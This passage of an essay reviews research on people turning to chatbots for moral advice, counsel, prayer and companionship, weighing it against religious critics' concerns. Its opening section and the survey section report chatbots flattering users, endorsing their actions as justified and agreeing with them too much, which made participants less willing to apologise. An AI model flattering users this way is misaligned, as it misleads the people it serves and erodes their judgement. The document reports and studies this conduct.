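The size of the effect is hard to interpret because there was no neutral chatbot. In the live conversations, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025, an earlier version of the paper). The ten percent is the difference between the approving chatbot's users and the critical one's. Approval may have hardened people, criticism may have softened them, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they had trouble creating a neutral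 version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

The participants also reported their intentions at the end of a single session. Nobody checked afterwards who had apologised, and some who felt sorry that evening may have changed their minds by the next morning.

In the experiment most interesting to the religious critics, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. So a warning label would not have protected Anna, and flattery from a friend would have done her no more good than flattery from a machine, just as King Ahab got no good from the four hundred prophets who told him what he wanted to hear.

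The experiments therefore support the harm-based critique but neither support nor weaken the others. If a chatbot had told Anna she had been cruel, she might have gone back to her brother sooner, but Leo XIV would still object that she had been talking to a mirror.

### Advice, memory and practice

The argument about moral thinking rests on the assumption that people who delegate their reflection accept the answers they get. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found that people do at least act on them. In their trial with 2,302 British participants, 75 percent of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks afterwards, and the figure was 60 percent even for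 severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with a casual conversation.

Some of these people may have understood the advice and agreed with it rather than deferred to it. An experiment published by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues in 2023 is more worrying, because it suggests that people can defer without noticing, and they can then hardly go back and look for the reasons. The researchers gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five, along with advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for both answers on different occasions. Participants leaned towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, and most said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

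It is harder to test whether judgement weakens through disuse, and the closest experiments are about schoolwork and programming. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48 percent, but when its users sat an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had practised without AI. Those given hints did about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

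This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a Socratic chatbot. But the students failed to acquire a new skill, whereas the risk for Anna is losing one she already has, the ability to apologise. The trial therefore bears more directly on the Vatican's worry about children than on adults who occasionally use a chatbot. It also tested mathematics, where a teacher can mark the answers, and there is no agreed way to mark an apology.

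Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found a similar drawback among adults in 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete a task with unfamiliar software tools, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, and the others averaged 67 percent. Programmers who had asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had let it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious.

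The Adventist committee's warning about the brain probably comes from a study that Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions while they wrote. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of the 18 in each other group.

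Less brain activity during an easier task is not damage, and the researchers asked journalists not to write about "brain rot". Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The study fits RaShan Frost's complaint about sermons better than the committee's claim about harm. If scripture affects a preacher while he prepares a sermon, it has probably had little chance to affect one who cannot remember what he wrote the day before.

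### Robot preachers

In 2023 the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues published three studies comparing human preachers with artificial ones. For one, on religious commitment, they surveyed 398 visitors to the Kyoto temple where Tensho Goto defended a robot preacher. The visitors had heard a sermon from either the robot, called Mindar, or a human priest. Those who heard the robot found the preacher less credible and gave smaller donations. The researchers did not randomly assign visitors to a sermon, so the two audiences may have differed from the start.

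The researchers therefore ran an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where 239 people heard the same sermon from either a priest or a small humanoid robot called Pepper. Again the robot seemed less credible and drew smaller donations, and its listeners were less willing to share the message or hand out temple leaflets. In an online experiment, 274 American Christians read the same sermon. Those who believed an AI had written it found it less credible, partly because they thought an AI could not think or feel as a person does.

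Jackson and colleagues explain this with a theory from the study of cultural evolution. Preachers ask people to believe things they cannot check, so listeners look for signs that the preacher believes them too, such as fasting, poverty or a life of service, and a robot makes no such sacrifices. Swami Sarvapriyananda made a similar point when he said that a guru must have lived what he teaches, but in the experiments the idea becomes a prediction about what congregations will do.

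All three studies measured reactions to one sermon, soon after people had heard or read it. Mindar delivers a fixed text through a silicone face on a metal frame, and its appearance may explain some of the visitors' coolness. The studies also predate most people's use of modern chatbots, and listeners who now ask one for advice every week might react differently.

These studies did not test a pastor preaching an AI-written sermon himself, which is much more common than a robot in the pulpit. He may have years of visible service behind him, which could lend the words credibility whoever wrote them. The online experiment suggests that he would lose some of that credibility if his congregation found out. Following the Southern Baptist advice to be open about AI could therefore weaken the sermon.

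### Why a month is too short

The longest of these trials of chatbot use lasted six weeks, while the communal objection is about what happens to a congregation over decades. Longer trials would only partly reduce this mismatch.

The larger problem is that the trials assign individuals, so they cannot detect an effect that appears only when nearly everyone in a community has changed. In the invented congregation, 100 members each seek counsel ten times a year. If researchers gave ten of them a chatbot, and those ten took 60 percent of their requests to it, the congregation would lose 60 requests out of 1,000. The average member would give counsel 9.4 times a year instead of ten, a change too small for anyone to notice. If all 100 members did the same, the average would fall to four, and the loss of practice might then lead still more people to use chatbots.

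Comparing individuals can hide the damage. If Anna uses a chatbot instead of asking her friend for help, the friend loses something too. A researcher who put Anna in the chatbot group and her friend in the comparison group would find both a little worse off, and might conclude that chatbots made no difference.

Medical researchers face a similar problem with vaccines, which also protect the neighbours of the people who receive them, so they sometimes assign whole villages instead of individuals. A trial of chatbots could recruit 100 congregations and ask 50, chosen by lot, to try something like the fast that Leo XIV recommends. Members of those 50 would agree that for two years they would take personal troubles to one another before taking them to a chatbot. The researchers would then count pastoral visits, ask members whom they had last gone to for help, and find out whether people who had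 never liked chatbots still had someone to talk to.

Such a trial would need a great many people, because members of one congregation resemble one another. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of participants by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. With 100 congregations of 100 members and a *ρ* of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 10,000 participants would tell researchers about as much as 1,700 unconnected people. Congregations willing to take part would also be unusual, and the researchers would have to excuse anyone who had nobody safe to confide in.

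Even a two-year trial would not show what happens to children who grow up in a church where adults seldom ask one another for advice. By the time a trial long enough to show that, perhaps twenty years, reported its results, nobody would be using the chatbot it had tested. Several of these experiments used GPT-4o, which newer models have already far surpassed.

To study effects on that scale, researchers will have to compare communities that have chosen different rules. The Amish are an obvious choice, since each church decides for itself and neighbouring churches are otherwise much alike. But a church may bar chatbots because its members already depend on one another, in which case their closeness would have led to the rule rather than resulted from it.

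## What surveys and interviews show

Experiments cannot show how many people would choose to take a question like Anna's to a chatbot, because researchers decide who uses one. Pollsters have tried to measure this, but their figures range from one in 25 American adults to a third of young people across 16 countries.

### Trusting AI as much as a pastor

Barna's *Insights on Tech, Media and Faith in 2026* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,514 American adults in November 2025. Nearly one in three said spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, including two in five Gen Z and millennial respondents. About four in ten practising Christians said AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth.

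Gloo, Barna's partner in the research, published more of the results in May in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*. It reports that 34 percent of practising Christians trust AI's spiritual guidance as much as a pastor's. But 73 percent worry about people losing their faith because of AI, 72 percent about AI replacing pastors, and 65 percent about it becoming a substitute for God.

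Barna's vice president of research, Daniel Copeland, says Christians are trusting AI and fearing it "in the same breath". Some must be, because the two shares, 34 and 73 percent, add up to 107. But as few as 7 percent of practising Christians may both rate AI as highly as a pastor and worry about lost faith. The rest could each hold only one of these views, and a pastor would need to talk to a congregation divided in this way differently from one whose members each held both.

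The comparison with pastors is also ambiguous. An atheist who trusts neither a pastor nor a chatbot on spiritual matters could say that he trusts them equally. Practising Christians are less likely to have meant this, but they may have been thinking of pastors in general and might have answered differently about their own.

Gloo sells technology to churches and ministries, including an AI platform that it calls "values-aligned". It benefits both from Christians' openness to AI and from their fear that ordinary AI will mislead them, because it sells an alternative. This interest does not make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look at what people do as well as what they say they trust.

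Practising Christians told Barna that they mostly use AI to look things up, learn how to do a task, get advice on a decision, follow the news or improve their writing. Questions about faith came near the bottom of their list of uses. Nearly half said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but only about a third had asked it for spiritual guidance or asked it about the Bible in the past month. That third would include anyone who only asked where a verse came from, which few religious critics would object to.

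### Why the totals differ

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February, 42 percent of American adults said they ever used chatbots to search for information, 10 percent for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship.

Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, reported a far higher figure, classing 27 percent of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". The figure for young people is higher still. Gallup and a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, and a third said they had used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

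| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship, ever | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use the internet | Any of seven uses, from entertainment to romantic chat, in the past six months | 27% |
| Barna | Practising US Christians | Spiritual guidance or questions about the Bible, in the past month | About a third |
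| Gallup, reported by Gault | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Companionship | 33% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Advice | 68% |

Most of the gap between the two American totals comes from what the pollsters counted. The Elon survey counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes as a "companion user". One purpose was entertainment, so asking ChatGPT for a funny poem could qualify. This group made up 27 percent of internet users, and 38 percent of the group had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices. That is about 10 percent of internet users, the same as Pew's figure for emotional support or advice. One in five companion users had turned to AI for companionship when lonely, or about 5 percent of internet users, close to Pew's 4 percent.

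The form of a question also affects the answers. The Elon researchers asked companion users which things they had done in the past six months, and 32 percent said they had discussed their feelings or things on their minds. But 50 percent of the same people agreed with the statement "I use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings". The statement is a little broader, but survey respondents also tend to agree with statements they are given.

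Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes researchers who learned that many young people rejected the term "AI companion" because of its stigma but were comfortable with "AI character". A poll that asks about companions may therefore miss teenagers who talk to a character every night. The word "advice", by contrast, is too broad. It can mean help with a revision timetable or with a break-up, so Gallup's 68 percent is weak evidence of how many young people seek counsel.

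Headlines can also make a modest answer sound dramatic. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth ministry. Most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, but many people could say the same of a stranger.

About one in ten American adults therefore seems to use chatbots for conversations like Anna's. That is more than 20 million people, but far fewer than the surveys of trust might suggest.

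### What users think of it

In the Elon survey, 59 percent of people preferred talking to friends or family, 11 percent preferred talking to AI, and 27 percent valued both about equally. Those who preferred AI make up about 3 percent of American internet users. Only 6 percent of people in the survey said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking to other people, although 35 percent said it agreed with them too much.

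MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) found more favorable views. Of 1,025 Americans, 79 percent said AI had been a positive influence on their lives overall and 67 percent said so of their personal lives, while about 4 percent reported a negative effect in either. But these questions were about AI in general, so a positive answer could reflect uses such as planning holidays.

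People also can't easily report some of the losses that religious critics describe. If Anna had answered the MIT survey the next morning, she could honestly have said that AI had helped her, without knowing what her friend might have said.

Users are more pessimistic about AI's effect on other people than on themselves. Most companion users in the Elon survey expect AI to bring more isolation and loneliness. Similarly, practising Christians worry about other people's faith while finding AI useful for their own. They may be flattering themselves, or they may have noticed that something harmless for one person can harm a community when everybody does it.

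### Why people confide in a chatbot

In the same survey, 39 percent said they had told AI things they would not tell other people. One person did not want to bother a husband, friends and family with crying. Others described shame about the past, their sexuality, or arguments with a partner that they never mentioned to friends. Many said AI did not judge them.

Only 31 percent of them had complete trust or a lot of trust that their conversations were private. People who call a chatbot private often seem to mean that nobody they know will find out what they typed, and they worry less about the company seeing it than about their sister or their pastor. This makes sense in a community that shames or excludes people.

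Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found similar reasons in 5,370 posts and their comments from 11 Reddit forums. Four forums were for users of AI companions, four were for Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, and the other three covered mental health, spirituality and the future of technology. The researchers read the posts, labelled what people described, and grouped the labels into themes. They paraphrased what people wrote to protect the writers' identities.

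Besides anonymity and freedom from judgement, people valued being able to talk to a chatbot at any time without wearing it out. One person saw a therapist every month or two and used AI when they needed to vent sooner. Another kept quiet among friends to avoid burdening them. A Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby asked for a translation of the Heart Sutra, a short scripture, and thought AI was better than nothing.

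Religious users often had doubts about using chatbots. A Christian who felt that prayers about anxiety and relationships were going unanswered had begun asking ChatGPT for faith-based guidance. The guidance helped, which made the writer afraid of turning to ChatGPT more than to God. In the Muslim and Christian forums, most people distrusted chatbots as sources of religious information. One Buddhist described a grieving friend who spent hours a day with ChatGPT and had stopped joining their weekend visits to Buddhist centres. Critics worry about this kind of displacement, but the Buddhist also thought the conversations were helping the friend to heal.

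The study is a good source of people's reasons, but it cannot show how many people hold them. Fans of AI companions go to the forums about them, and people who tried a chatbot once and forgot about it seldom post. Huang and colleagues also took the latest 500 posts from each forum and discarded fewer than one in ten as irrelevant, which is surprising because most posts in a general forum about Christianity have nothing to do with AI.

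Several of these reasons reflect a wish to speak without consequences. This benefits someone who wants to admit an embarrassing thought, but someone with suicidal thoughts may need another person to act. One person in the Elon survey hid such thoughts from a therapist, for fear of being forced into hospital, but told a chatbot, which felt safe because it would not act.

### Chaplains who built their own chatbots

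A chaplain's job includes much of what these users want. University chaplains in the Nordic countries see students of any faith or none, do not diagnose them, and can often give them more time than a therapist can. For *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 of these chaplains in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In sessions of about an hour, each chaplain made four chatbots with OpenAI's tool for customising ChatGPT. One was for students in general, and the other three were for invented students, one facing a change of identity, one a bereavement and one questions of faith. The chaplains then tested their chatbots by writing to them as a student might.

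Some chaplains were cautiously hopeful, but most thought the chatbots fell short and complained that they talked too much. A Norwegian chaplain observed that a student who writes "I recently lost my mother" gets 300 words back. Chaplains often say almost nothing at first, and one from Finland called silent presence a powerful tool. Several felt that the chatbots kept asking for something, such as more information or another question to answer.

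A developer could correct much of this. The chaplains had about five minutes for each chatbot and little experience with the software. A single instruction to keep replies to two sentences might have changed their impressions. Silence is difficult in on-screen text, though, because a chatbot that does not answer looks broken.

Their other complaints are harder to fix, and support the argument that counsel must come from a person. A Swedish chaplain said he could read a student a chatbot's advice on finding meaning and it would be correct, but the student would be disappointed, because the same points are in any self-help book. He thought it mattered more to hear from someone who had struggled with the question, since that is "a meeting between two lives". Others said they helped students to carry what they had brought, which included taking responsibility for their own replies to the students.

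It is also the opposite of what the chatbots' admirers told researchers. A user may be glad not to burden anyone, while a chaplain regrets the same fact because it means nobody is helping the user. Which of them is right may depend on the burden. Anna might reasonably spare her friends a complaint about her brother's tone of voice, but friends expect to help her cope with her father's death.

One chaplain in Norway had met students who talked to Snapchat's chatbot before they came to her. The chatbot seemed to help some of them, and they still wanted to see her. This offers some hope that chatbots will lead people to human help, but she would not have met students who talked only to the chatbot. Wester and colleagues did not interview students, and chaplains have an interest in believing that software cannot do their job.

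### Young Korean Christians and prayer tools

For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), Kwon, Yoo and colleagues first asked eight Christians in South Korea, all in their twenties, to keep prayer diaries for two weeks. From the diaries and interviews, the researchers concluded that the participants valued self-reflection, serenity, community and, above all, authenticity, meaning honesty and a real connection with God.

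One of the eight had asked ChatGPT to write his prayers. He was dissatisfied because it "wrote everything about my situation for me" and left him no time to work through the experience. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions.

The researchers then designed four imaginary tools and showed storyboards of them to 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had kept diaries. Fourteen said they would use a tool that searched their messages and photographs for things to thank God for. Thirteen would use one that printed out an old prayer of theirs at an unexpected moment, and 12 would use one that showed them similar prayers by strangers. Only nine wanted the tool that asked probing questions about a prayer.

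This is a difficulty for philosophers who recommend Socratic chatbots, because the least popular tool was the one that only asked questions. One woman compared it to an interview with a very analytical person. The most popular tool did much of the work for the user, although several people objected that gratitude means looking for one's own blessings. People may want help with the same effort that they believe makes a prayer worthwhile. However, the study had no working software, and with only 21 participants, a difference of five people could easily be chance.

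The interviews also help explain why someone might pray with a machine rather than a congregation. The man who had tried ChatGPT said Korean churches have strict ideas about the length and wording of a prayer, and he hated praying aloud where people would judge him. Another participant sometimes cried when she prayed in church, and lost her concentration as soon as she realised someone might see. But other participants in the diary study said that hearing people pray for one another gave them strength.

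Several participants pointed out that Christians can already pray unobserved without software. One said bringing in AI might turn prayer into a search for advice from someone who is not God, and another said he would rather just talk to God.

### Does AI friendship make people lonely?

In Gallup's study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who did not. Gault quotes the researchers' warning that their findings cannot settle whether chatbots isolate people, though critics could read them that way. The loneliness may have come before the AI use, or something else may have caused both. The same is true of the heavier ChatGPT users in Fang's trial.

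Comparing the loneliness of users and non-users can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are very lonely and score 8 out of 10 for loneliness, while the other 800 score 3. Half of the lonely ones and a tenth of the others make friends with a chatbot, which lowers each lonely user's score from 8 to 7 and has no effect on anyone else. The 180 users now average 5.2 and the 820 non-users 3.6, so the users look much lonelier even though the chatbot helped every lonely person who used it.

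The same mistake can make chatbots look better than they are. YouGov (2026) reports that the share of Australians who feel lonely fell from 39 percent in September 2025 to 29 percent in May 2026, while people were turning to chatbots in more personal ways. Only 15 percent had ever shared personal thoughts or feelings with one, so chatbots can hardly explain a ten-point fall across the whole population.

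Researchers can learn more by following the same people over time. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to see whether AI companionship predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later use. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), chatbots pretty clearly did not make people less lonely. The newspaper goes further in its headline, saying that talking to one "will just make you lonelier".

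A study like this can show which change came first, but not whether it caused the later one. The researchers recorded major life events, which would help them account for a bereavement like Anna's, but a lingering quarrel with a brother would be harder to account for. The randomised trials that compared chatbots with word games, journals and other students are therefore better evidence about loneliness, even though they lasted only a few weeks.
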